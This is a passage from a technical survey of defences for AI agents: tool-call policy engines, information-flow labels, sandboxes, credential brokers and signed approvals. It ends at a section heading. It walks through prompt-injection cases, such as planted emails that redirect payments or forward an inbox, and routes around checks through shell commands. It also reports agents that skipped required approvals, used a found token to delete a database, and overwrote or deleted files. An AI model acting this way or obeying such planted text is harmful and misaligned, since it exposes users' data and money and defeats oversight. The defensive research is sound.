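A token that lets an agent pay invoice 1042 usually doesn't restrict who receives the money. A program that inspects each tool call before it runs can also check the recipient, even when nobody is available to answer a prompt. ScopeGate did this simply, by comparing the proposed bank account with a fixed list. Policy engines cover many tools and evaluate each call using its inputs and the current state of the task. Information-flow systems also track where each piece of data came from. In all three, ordinary software makes the decision, not the agent's model.

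### Progent: rules about tools and their inputs

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, which turns out to be `alice`. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection with instructions to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`.

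By then, the Progent policy includes a rule for Slack messages. In Progent's notation it is roughly:

```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }, fallback return msg
```

The rule names a tool, sets a condition on its inputs and specifies what happens if Progent blocks the call. Here, the agent gets an error message and can continue with the task. For each call, Progent checks the rules that forbid use of that tool, then the rules that allow it. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call.

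| Proposed call | Rule for that tool | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Post the summary to `alice` on Slack | The condition holds | Allowed |
| Post the summary to `bob` on Slack | The condition fails | Refused |
| Email the inbox to `eve@evil.com` | None | Refused |

Nobody could have written the Slack rule at the start, because the agent learned the account name along the way. Progent therefore has a language model write a first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, compares the old and new policies. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

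$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The solver searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If it finds one, as it does when an update adds permission to send email, the update needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen beforehand. An update that limits Slack messages to `alice` allows no such call, so it doesn't need approval. Only 6% of updates in the tests needed approval.

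Those few approvals can be hard to judge. A person would have to let the agent use Slack but refuse to let it write to Eve, even though both permissions are expansions prompted by an email.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them. With Progent, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Progent approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check could not block anything. The result mostly shows that the model writing the policies resisted the injections. When Progent kept its first policy throughout, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, though Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

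In a system with a coordinator and six subagents, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. All the agents shared one policy, so the test did not cover Progent's option to give each subagent its own.

### FORGE: rules that span agents and steps

A Progent rule looks at one call at a time. FORGE, the system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, also consults the history. It records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, linking each event to any later event it may have influenced. People write the rules in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. One rule refuses an email to an outsider if untrusted text has influenced it and it may carry sensitive data:

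```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Suppose a research agent reads a supplier's document and sends a summary to a mail agent that has read a confidential file. FORGE marks the document as untrusted. The mail agent's email depends on the summary, which depends on the document, so the email is marked untrusted too, even though the mail agent never opened the document. The email also depends on the confidential file, so FORGE blocks it.

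Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system of five agents that looks for side effects of medicines in US drug-label data. The agents were supposed to get approval from a supervising agent before each query session. Without FORGE, they made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. The test involved no attacker. The agents had skipped the approval step, and when FORGE blocked a query, they got approval and tried again.

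Blocking tool calls can improve an agent's work. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE blocked calls that broke the airline's rules and told the agent why. This raised the average share of successful trials across three models from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one model did slightly worse.

### AGENTCAP: a short-lived token for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine a policy engine with narrow tokens. The engine checks each proposed call and, if it approves, issues a signed token that a gateway verifies before the call runs. Their banking policy sets these conditions for sending money:

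| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| Declared purpose | The agent must say it is paying a bill or sending a payment |
| Earlier step | The agent must already have permission to check the balance |
| Trust score of at least 0.8 | An agent with a recent refusal can't send money |
| 30 seconds, one call | The token soon expires and works once |
| Protected recipient | The recipient's details can't come only from untrusted text |

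The declared purpose adds little protection against injection, because the model supplies it. The condition on the recipient matters more, because it rejects an account number that appears only in an email but accepts one that the user also typed in the request.

The trust score limits an attacker who keeps probing the rules, but it could also let an attacker disrupt a company by stopping its payments with one planted email. The score starts at 0.8 by default, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7, so a single refused call lowers it to 0.56. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score, so the agent would need 79 of them before it could send money again.

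With AGENTCAP, an agent can give a subagent a token that expires sooner or allows fewer calls, but the action and resource stay the same. Unlike a macaroon, the token can't be narrowed from all invoices to one. In small controlled scenarios, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

### Tracking an email address from inbox to blocked send

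CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In CaMeL, as described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request, and a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted data. The interpreter that runs the plan records where each value came from and checks that origin before every tool call. CaMeL also records who may receive each value, according to *SPA* (2026).

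*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and lists the people allowed to read it. If a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

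Suppose a user asks an agent to send Dana the draft budget at the new address in her latest email. An attacker has sent an email in Dana's name that gives the attacker's own address. With a policy that requires a trusted recipient, FIDES would handle the request as follows:

| Step | What happens | Status of the address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner reads the user's request and asks for Dana's latest email | Not yet known |
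| 2 | The email tool returns the message, and FIDES hides the body in a variable | Untrusted, and invisible to the planner |
| 3 | A separate model with no tools extracts the address into a second variable | Still untrusted |
| 4 | The planner proposes to send the budget to the address in that variable | Untrusted input to a trusted request |
| 5 | The policy check finds an untrusted recipient | FIDES refuses the call |

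The planner never receives the email, so an instruction hidden in it can't redirect the planner. The separate model reads the email and may follow the instruction, but its output stays labeled as untrusted whatever it contains.

Labels also combine when an agent merges data. If input $j$ has a set of permitted readers $R_j$, the result has

$$\text{trusted} = \bigwedge_j \text{trusted}_j, \qquad R = \bigcap_j R_j$$

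A summary is trusted only if all its sources are, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dev another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. A second FIDES policy blocks sending data to anyone who may not read it, so it could stop the budget from reaching the attacker even if the address had seemed trustworthy.

The first policy would also block Dana's real address if it arrived in a genuine email, because the label records only the content's source, not whether the content is true. To finish the job, the agent would need to get the address from the user or from a source the company trusts, such as a staff directory.

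FIDES can relax the rule for answers that carry very little information. An agent might ask the separate model whether an email contains a meeting request and accept only yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. But Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a one-word answer can still cause serious harm. If the question is whether a draft is approved for release, a false "yes" could lead the agent to send confidential data outside the company. So the software must also check whether the source has the authority to answer.

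### Labels in systems of several agents

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with one agent. CaMeL was also designed for a single agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that untrusted text can be treated as trusted if each agent in a group runs its own copy of CaMeL. A parent agent can insert a value from an email into its instructions for a subagent, and the subagent's planner treats those instructions as trusted. The proposed remedy, Multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Anything that came from a tool must travel through the data channel with its record of origin attached, and the subagent's planner can't read that data.

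Restrictive labels also tend to spread. Once an agent with memory reads something confidential, a cautious system treats everything it later produces as confidential too. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with five working agents and tasks of 20 tool calls, four of which introduced sensitive data. Compared with letting agents communicate directly, routing messages through a central orchestrator increased the share of calls with a restrictive label by about five percentage points, and a hierarchy increased it by about four. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. The simulation had no language model and no way to remove a label, so it shows how labels spread under the most cautious rules.

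*Sightline* (2026) tries to keep only the labels of inputs that influenced a tool call. On AgentDojo, it removed more unnecessary labels than any of seven alternatives, and no attack got past a policy that required trusted inputs. But it has to estimate which inputs influenced the model, and a wrong estimate could remove a label that should have blocked a call.

### Security results and lost work

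The table shows results on AgentDojo, where the comparison in each row is with the same kind of agent without the system's protection.

| System | Agent's model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| FORGE, with its own policy | GPT-4o | 25.2% → 1.7% | 79.0% → 57.3% |
| AGENTCAP | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | Down 3.1 points |
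| AGENTCAP | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | Down 7.2 points |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 attacks → 0 | 84% → 50%, averaged over four types of work |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on this benchmark with comparable task performance. Shi and colleagues are less favourable, noting that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's design and affects its usefulness.

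The rows aren't directly comparable. Attack success rates for the unprotected GPT-4o agents differ by 20 percentage points, so the test conditions clearly mattered. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent and AGENTCAP on the same attacks and found similar security, but Progent completed only 68.0% of ordinary tasks, while AGENTCAP completed 78.4%. By their figures, Progent reduced task completion by about 13 percentage points, which is not negligible. However, they were testing a competitor and ran each condition only once.

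The result for FIDES comes partly from how the test was set up. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which no company could do for future attacks. They also judged that three attacks AgentDojo had scored as successful were not real successes. The work the agent could no longer do under FIDES is more informative. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES prevents.

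These 2025 scores come from models that are now old. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with the weaker GPT-4o. But newer models have not eliminated the loss in completed tasks. *APPA* (2026) tested FIDES and a new system, also called APPA, on three later models, using a different benchmark. In one of its two settings, an add-on version of FIDES completed 36–45% of tasks without a successful attack, while APPA completed 69–77%. After a refusal, APPA tries another permitted way to finish the task, which is probably better than loosening the rules.

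AgentDojo may be becoming less useful as a benchmark. The APPA researchers left it out because, they report, frontier models resist its attacks with no defence at all. Yet Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that a third of its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Its attacks are also fixed, so it does little to test a defence against an attacker who studies that defence's particular policy. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks aimed at Progent's policy updates, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave such tests to future work.

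### Who writes the rules

Somebody has to decide what each agent may do. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's policies by hand after reading the tool descriptions and the benchmark's tasks. They fixed the policies before testing, which was fair, but a company can't know in advance everything its employees will ask for. Hand-written rules can also conflict. AGENTCAP's policy checker found that a customer-service policy let nobody delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another excluded. Checking policies this way can catch such conflicts before the system is in use.

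A model can write rules quickly, but any mistakes it makes end up in them. Progent's solver can prove that a change doesn't widen a policy, but not that the first policy was right. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent with model-written rules cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped them all. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that Progent's generated rules also often blocked legitimate inputs that the model had not anticipated.

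FORGE can use a model to translate written company rules into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation is not guaranteed to be correct. They recommend checking before use that every written requirement has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the original text. A person can do this review once for each application, which is a better use of human judgment than answering hundreds of approval prompts in a hurry. The review still takes effort, and none of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed fully combined low effort with formal rules and deterministic enforcement.

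A correct rule can still fail if the system enforces it with a credential that allows more than the rule does. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential for sending any mail. The mail service checks that credential correctly, so it would deliver any message to any recipient.

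### Calls that take another route

A policy engine can check only the calls that reach it. FORGE covers tool calls in several agent toolkits and web requests made through two common Python libraries, but not lower-level network connections. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its tools without changes to the agent, but the proxy misses calls to tools built into the agent. AGENTCAP assumes that an attacker can't bypass its gateway.

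A rule on a dedicated deletion tool would therefore not have stopped the PocketOS agent. A rule against all shell commands might have, but a coding agent needs a shell for much of its work. Any script it runs there can send requests that bypass the engine.

Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) prove in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* that their design for checking tool calls stays safe whatever the model produces. But the proof assumes that the checks are correct and that every action passes through them, a requirement Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation.

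### Many small payments

A series of permitted calls can also add up to a forbidden result. Suppose a policy blocks any payment above \$500, and forged invoices lead an agent to make 40 payments of \$490 to a supplier on the approved list. Every payment passes the check, but the company loses \$19,600.

To prevent this, the software must remember what the agent has already spent. With a limit of \$5,000 per run, the rule for the $n$th payment $m_n$ becomes

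$$\text{allow} \iff m_n \le 500 \;\land\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \le 5000$$

The first ten payments come to \$4,900. The eleventh would bring the total to \$5,390, so the software refuses it.

The spending total has to cover all the agents working on the task. If an orchestrator starts ten subagents and each has its own \$5,000 limit, they can spend \$50,000 between them. A shared total can also fail if two agents check it at the same moment. Suppose the agents have spent \$4,600 of a shared \$5,000 limit, and two subagents each propose to pay \$400. The software checks both payments against the same \$4,600 and allows both, so the total reaches \$5,400. Zhou and Zhang propose checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step, so that once the first subagent has reserved its \$400, nothing is left for the second.

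If a payment request times out, the money may or may not have been sent, so Zhou and Zhang advise keeping the amount reserved until the payment service confirms the outcome. A shared identifier would let the service recognize an exact repeat of the request. But an agent may respond to the timeout by splitting the payment in two or using another tool, and the service would then treat the new requests as separate payments.

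Few of these systems limit totals:

| System | What it can limit over several calls |
|---|---|
| Progent | Nothing directly, since its rules refer to the inputs of one call |
| FORGE | Sequences of actions, but rate limits need extra bookkeeping |
| AGENTCAP | The number of calls per token, not the sum of money |
| CaMeL and FIDES | Where data may go, not how much an agent spends |
| ToolFence and Bounded Agents | Budgets, according to Zhou and Zhang |
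| Lo and colleagues' design | Use of resources, through quotas |

AGENTCAP's limit is weaker than it looks because an agent can request a new token for each payment. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe no overall limit on the number of tokens. Lo and colleagues' proof covers only agents that act one after another, and Bounded Agents also relies on the software deciding one request at a time.

A spending limit would not catch forbidden results that involve no spending, such as the report of raw invoice rows in Hossain and colleagues' example. FORGE or FIDES could catch that report if somebody had labelled the rows as confidential.

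A spending limit also has to apply across runs. If the total resets every night, an agent that loses \$4,900 in each of 30 nightly runs costs the company \$147,000 without exceeding its limit.

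## Limits set by the operating system and the receiving service

A script that bypasses a policy engine still needs the operating system to open files and online services to handle its requests. Limits in those two places can still work no matter which program makes the request.

### 290 reports of agents damaging files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by researchers from two American universities and Microsoft, draws on 290 public reports about 13 harnesses, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. (Developers often call running an agent without approval prompts "YOLO mode".) Of these, 205 were complaints filed on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then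 had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused harm. In the first two groups, agents overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets in 17%. In four in ten of the cases with a known outcome, at least some data was permanently lost.

Automatic approval, where users let the agent act without prompts, contributed to 80 reports, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31. The 80 reports don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than answering prompts by hand, because nobody knows how many sessions used each method. Prompts also would not have prevented all of the damage, because people often approve harmful requests.

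Failures in the harness were more common, contributing to 218 reports. In 77 of them, a rule covered the harness's own file tools but not shell commands that reached the same files. In 52 cases, which may overlap with those 77, a filter checked a command's text instead of its effect. A limit in the operating system avoids both problems because it applies to the file, however a program tries to reach it.

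### Holding changes back for review

The researchers built a Linux filesystem called YoloFS, which sits between an agent's commands and the real files. Suppose an agent builds a project that relies on outside code, and that code is malicious. An ordinary approval prompt would show only a routine build command. YoloFS handles it as follows:

1. The build runs without a prompt. YoloFS stores its changes separately, so the agent sees the changed files but the real ones stay as they were.
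2. The malicious code tries to read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. Nobody can undo a leak, so YoloFS pauses the read and asks the user about that particular file. If no answer arrives in time, it denies access.
3. When the command finishes, the agent receives a list of changed files and blocked reads. It can return to a snapshot taken before the command.
4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and applies or discards them. The agent can't apply its own changes or answer its own permission requests.

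The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden harmful effect, such as a formatting script that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and consulted the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, including the deletion of a source folder during a deployment, but the real files were intact.

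Those three cases would depend on the user's review, but no people took part in the test. The projects also contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. A user who returns to hundreds of changes after an overnight run may approve them as carelessly as people approve prompts, although the list at least shows what the commands did.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, with almost the same success rate. Codex also needed 0.4. YoloFS slowed reading and writing by at most 2% in the researchers' speed tests. YoloFS can't hold back a deletion that an agent requests from an online service, because that deletion doesn't change a file on the user's computer.

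### How a sandbox confines a command

YoloFS is a research system, but Claude Code and Codex already offer sandboxes that limit which files and network addresses a command can reach. If an agent runs a project's tests and one of them tries to change a file in the user's home folder and then send data to an unfamiliar server, a sandbox can block both actions.

1. **The harness sets the limits.** Before it starts the tests, it turns the user's settings into a list of folders that they may change and rules for network access.
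2. **The operating system applies them.** On a Mac, both products use Seatbelt, which runs a process under a profile of permitted operations. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, which gives the process a restricted view of the computer's files. Codex adds seccomp, which blocks selected requests to the operating system.
3. **The test tries to change the file.** The operating system returns an error, whatever language or command the test uses.
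4. **The test tries to connect.** In Claude Code's sandbox, traffic must pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that compares the requested hostname with an approved list. Codex blocks network access by default.

A command that runs tests can start dozens of other programs. Each new process inherits the restrictions of the process that started it and can't lift them, so a deletion in a nested script is subject to the same limits as the original command. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes how Cursor relies on this to confine every process that a command starts. In Claude Code, subagents' shell commands also run under the parent agent's sandbox settings, which avoids the inheritance gaps found in some permission modes.

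The default limits are as follows:

| | Claude Code | Codex, usual preset |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until someone enables it | On |
| Where commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The working folder and temporary folders |
| Network access | No hosts until someone approves them | Off |
| Protected files inside the working folder | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, git hooks and others | Git's records and Codex's settings |

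The protected files matter because a command that could edit the harness's settings might expand its own access or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox.

Reading is less restricted. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default read almost the entire computer, including credential files. An agent with these settings could still have found the token that the PocketOS agent used, but it would have needed a connection to Railway to delete anything with it.

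### Effects on the number of prompts

A sandbox lets the harness run many commands without asking, because the sandbox's limits apply whether or not a person approves each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At Cursor, sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox.

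Both companies measured their own products, and neither published the number of sessions or said whether the agents did less damage. The percentages also measure different things. Claude Code's figure is for approval prompts, which were numerous because it originally asked before most commands, while Cursor's is for how often an agent stopped. It is still easy to believe that sandboxing reduces interruptions, since sandboxed commands no longer need individual approval.

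### Work that a sandbox blocks

Some ordinary development tools fail inside a sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker, which runs software in containers, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers can't connect either, even to an approved host, because they try to connect directly instead of through the sandbox's proxy. On a Mac, git can't reach a remote server over SSH. Users can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access.

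Sandboxes that didn't suit the work contributed to the problems in 41 of the 290 reports. Some blocked tests or builds, and repeated offers to run the command outside the sandbox encouraged users to turn the sandbox off. Others left important files writable or secrets readable. In the researchers' 11 tests of commands with hidden harmful effects, Codex's sandbox blocked each command, and Codex then asked to run it outside the sandbox. The prompt showed the command but not those effects.

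Claude Code can also retry a blocked command outside its sandbox. The user decides whether to allow the retry in manual mode, the classifier decides in auto mode, and the retry runs without approval in the mode that bypasses prompts. An administrator can forbid these retries. For headless runs, it also matters whether Claude Code is set to exit when the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing. By default, it runs commands without the sandbox. On native Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox for commands, but Codex does.

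Agents also need to be told about the limits. Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's agents repeatedly retried the same blocked command. Cursor changed the harness to report which restriction had caused the failure to the agent, and the agents recovered much better.

### What a sandbox does not control

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The harness's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. Users can confine these too by running the whole harness in a container or a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine.

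A sandbox can't detect what a request will do once it reaches an online service. Suppose an agent needs to read logs from a hosting company, and the user approves a connection to its API. A request to delete a database goes to the same address. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the hostname but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it would let both requests through. Blocking the host would prevent the deletion but also stop the agent from reading the logs.

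An approved connection can also carry data out. In its announcement, Anthropic called a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" by the sandbox, but it now warns in its documentation that any permitted network access can leak data the agent can read. OpenAI (2026) describes a stricter network policy for its own employees, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Employees can't override the limits administrators set. This policy restricts where data can go, but the company still has to trust the destinations it allows.

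A sandbox on a laptop also does not restrict a hosted MCP server or a subagent that another company runs. If the laptop's agent passes them a credential, they can use it from their own machines.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment is the simplest protection against theft. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs a project's software, then removes them before the agent starts. This works for a password needed only during installation, but the agent can't do any later work that needs the secret.

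A credential broker lets the agent use an account without holding the real credential. Claude Code's web version does this for git. The agent's sandbox contains a limited credential that works only with a proxy. When the agent tries to upload code, the proxy checks the credential, the destination and the branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. Because the proxy can interpret git requests, it can refuse an upload to the wrong branch, which a hostname check could not do. These checks don't cover the quality of code sent to the right branch.

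On a user's own computer, Claude Code can replace a credential with a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to approved hosts, so a command that leaks the placeholder doesn't expose the credential. But the agent can still do anything the credential permits at those hosts. A placeholder for PocketOS's token would not have prevented the deletion if Railway had been an approved host.

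To use placeholders, someone has to list each credential and turn on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On a Mac, the sandbox blocks all access to a listed credential file, so tools that need the file stop working.

Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, proposes a more general broker. One part decides whether to grant a request but can't access credentials, and another issues short-lived tokens but can't approve requests. Hartman's example is an agent that reads server metrics, queries a database, files a ticket and notifies staff. Normally it would hold four long-lived credentials at once. With the broker, it would first receive a token that can only read metrics and expires after 60 seconds, and it would have to ask again before querying the database.

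An agent hijacked at the first step could still ask for the database credential, because asking for it is part of the agent's job. The broker would then have to recognise that something was wrong. Hartman's claim that the attacker can't move on to the database, because the agent has no credential for it yet, is therefore too optimistic, though the proposal requires human approval for riskier requests.

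The broker would also plant fake credentials where an agent might find them. If the agent tried to use one, the broker would revoke all of the agent's real credentials. This could catch an agent that picks up tokens it was never given, as the PocketOS agent did, but only if the agent tried a fake token before a real one.

A broker is also an attractive target for attackers. Hartman points to the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a program that stores keys to many AI services, which affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Separating decisions from credentials helps, but a thief who obtained the stored credentials could use them without the broker's approval. Hartman's broker is an early draft standard, and the article reports no tests of it.

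### Separate accounts for agents

An agent with its own account can have less access to files than its user. In preview features for Windows, Microsoft (2025) gives agents a separate standard account without administrator powers and says they will reach only the resources a user explicitly grants. The features are off by default. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*, the agent works in its own Windows session, which uses fewer computing resources than a full virtual machine.

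Cloud services can make the same distinction. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. AWS recommends creating narrower roles for agents, because developers often let an agent use a role designed for a person. Kiro was running with its operator's permissions when it reportedly caused the outage at Amazon.

Companies that write their own agents can narrow a role further for each tool. Suppose the role grants permissions $R$, the security team has set a maximum $B$ for that role, and the agent asks for a session limited to $S$. The agent's permissions are then

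$$E = R \cap B \cap S$$

If the role allows reading and deleting but the session allows only reading, AWS refuses deletions. This resembles the intersection rule for subagents, except that the receiving service enforces it. Off-the-shelf agents such as Claude Code can't request a new session for each tool, so the developer has to choose a suitable role beforehand.

A developer may still give the agent an administrator's role. The security team could limit that role's permissions too, but the limit would also restrict the developer's own work. A separate role for the agent also gives little protection if the agent can find the developer's credentials on the same computer. Running the agent under a separate operating-system account could prevent it from reading the files that contain them.

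### Different rules for agent calls at AWS

AWS describes another solution for developers who share a role with an agent. Its MCP servers mark each request they forward, so the receiving service can apply a different rule to it. This matters because one of these servers gives agents access to more than 15,000 AWS operations through a single tool, so approving that tool in the harness does little to limit what the agent may do.

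AWS's official reference defines two such marks. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` records that a request came through one of AWS's MCP servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` identifies which one. AWS adds the marks itself, so the agent can't remove or forge them. If a developer's role allows reading and deleting files in S3, AWS's storage service, the developer's company could add a rule that refuses deletions carrying the first mark.

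| How the deletion reaches S3 | Marked? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer deletes the file on AWS's website | No | Allowed |
| An agent uses AWS's MCP server | Yes | Refused |
| An agent runs a shell command with the developer's role | No | Allowed |
| An agent runs a shell command with a read-only role | No | Refused |

The third row describes a serious gap for coding agents, which nearly always have a shell. AWS acknowledges the gap and recommends giving agents narrow roles, which apply to both routes, and removing general-purpose tools from agents that don't need them. The mark identifies only the route, so it can't show which agent made the call or whether a person approved it.

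Companies that run their own MCP servers have to write code to label requests from agents, and the label is only as trustworthy as that code. A service doesn't need to recognise agents if it protects an action for every caller, as Railway now does by delaying volume deletions.

Rules at the service also need maintenance. AWS used to let companies block its MCP server with rules that named special `aws-mcp` actions. According to its troubleshooting guide, AWS no longer applies those rules, so a rule that appears to block agents has no effect until the company rewrites it with the new marks.

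## Approvals tied to one exact action

AWS's marks don't show whether a person approved a request. Usually only the harness has that information, so the receiving service has to rely on the harness to get the right person's approval for the right action. If the user signed the exact action with a cryptographic key, the service could verify the approval itself and refuse any request that differed.

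If an approval isn't tied to one exact action, the action can change after the user says yes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents' tool calls. Of the eight that could be tested for this fault, four allowed the action to change between approval and execution. None of the ten produced a record of the approval that an outsider could verify.

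Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's chat offers little protection, because anyone who can write there can give it. In a study they cite, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both answers came from the stranger who had requested the reset. A one-time code sent to the user's phone is harder to obtain but isn't tied to a specific action, so an agent that has the code can use it for a different action.

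### Signing a payment of 100 euros

Suppose an agent wants to pay a plumber €100 from its user's bank account. A signed approval could work as follows:

1. Software that the agent can't control, such as a gateway run by the bank, converts the tool call into a standard form that includes every input: the amount, the currency, the plumber's account number and the payment reference. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any input changes.
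2. The gateway displays the payment on the user's phone, using the standard form instead of the agent's description.
3. If the user agrees, the phone signs the hash together with an expiry time and a number that the bank will accept only once. The private key stays on the phone, where the agent can't use it.
4. Before it pays, the bank computes the hash of the request it has received and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature, the expiry time and the single-use number.

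Let $h$ be the signed hash, $n$ the single-use number, $t$ the expiry time and $\sigma$ the signature. If request $a'$ arrives at time $s$, and $U$ is the set of numbers the bank has already accepted, then

$$\text{pay} \iff \sigma \text{ is valid for } (h, n, t) \;\land\; H(a') = h \;\land\; s < t \;\land\; n \notin U$$

With an expiry time of five minutes, the bank would respond like this:

| Request that reaches the bank | Check that fails | Result |
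|---|---|---|
| €100 to the plumber, two minutes after signing | None | Paid |
| €1,000 to the plumber | The hash differs | Refused |
| €100 to another account | The hash differs | Refused |
| €100 to the plumber, with the same approval again | The bank has already accepted the number | Refused |
| €100 to the plumber, first sent the next morning | The approval has expired | Refused |

As with a shared spending limit, the bank has to check the number and record it in one indivisible step.

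Kodathala and colleagues built a similar gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up). ASU stores the action when it asks for approval and later runs the stored copy, so the agent can't submit a different one. In scripted tests, ASU stopped attempts to substitute an action or reuse an approval. The same attempts always succeeded when approvals weren't tied to an action.

The standard form matters because agents can express one action in several ways. *Faramesh* (2026) gives the example of a refund, which should produce the same hash whatever order its customer, amount and currency appear in. It also uses a fixed table of equivalent names to treat "prod" and "production" as the same place to deploy software. A mistake in that table could let an approval for one target cover another.

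For a file or script, the hash has to cover the contents as well as the name, since the contents can change after approval. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) describes two remedies, which are to recompute the hash just before the action to detect any change, or to save a copy at approval and use that copy.

If Railway had required a signed approval for each volume deletion, the PocketOS agent could not have deleted a volume with only the token it found. Overnight pipelines would have needed an exemption from this requirement.

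### Who controls the description

A signature offers little protection if the agent writes the text that the user reads. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which is compromised, adds a hidden copy to an outside address and describes the rest of the email accurately. The researchers tested 15 language models as approvers on this case. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw a card generated from the actual tool call.

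Across the whole test, the card raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test materials. No people took part, so the results apply more to automatic reviewers than to users.

Using a separate phone instead of a trusted display on the computer running the agent made no measurable difference in these tests. A phone should still help if an attacker controls that computer. Even on a phone, though, a passkey (a cryptographic login credential stored on the device) signs data without displaying it, so the user relies on the page or app to show the action correctly.

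### The European payment rule

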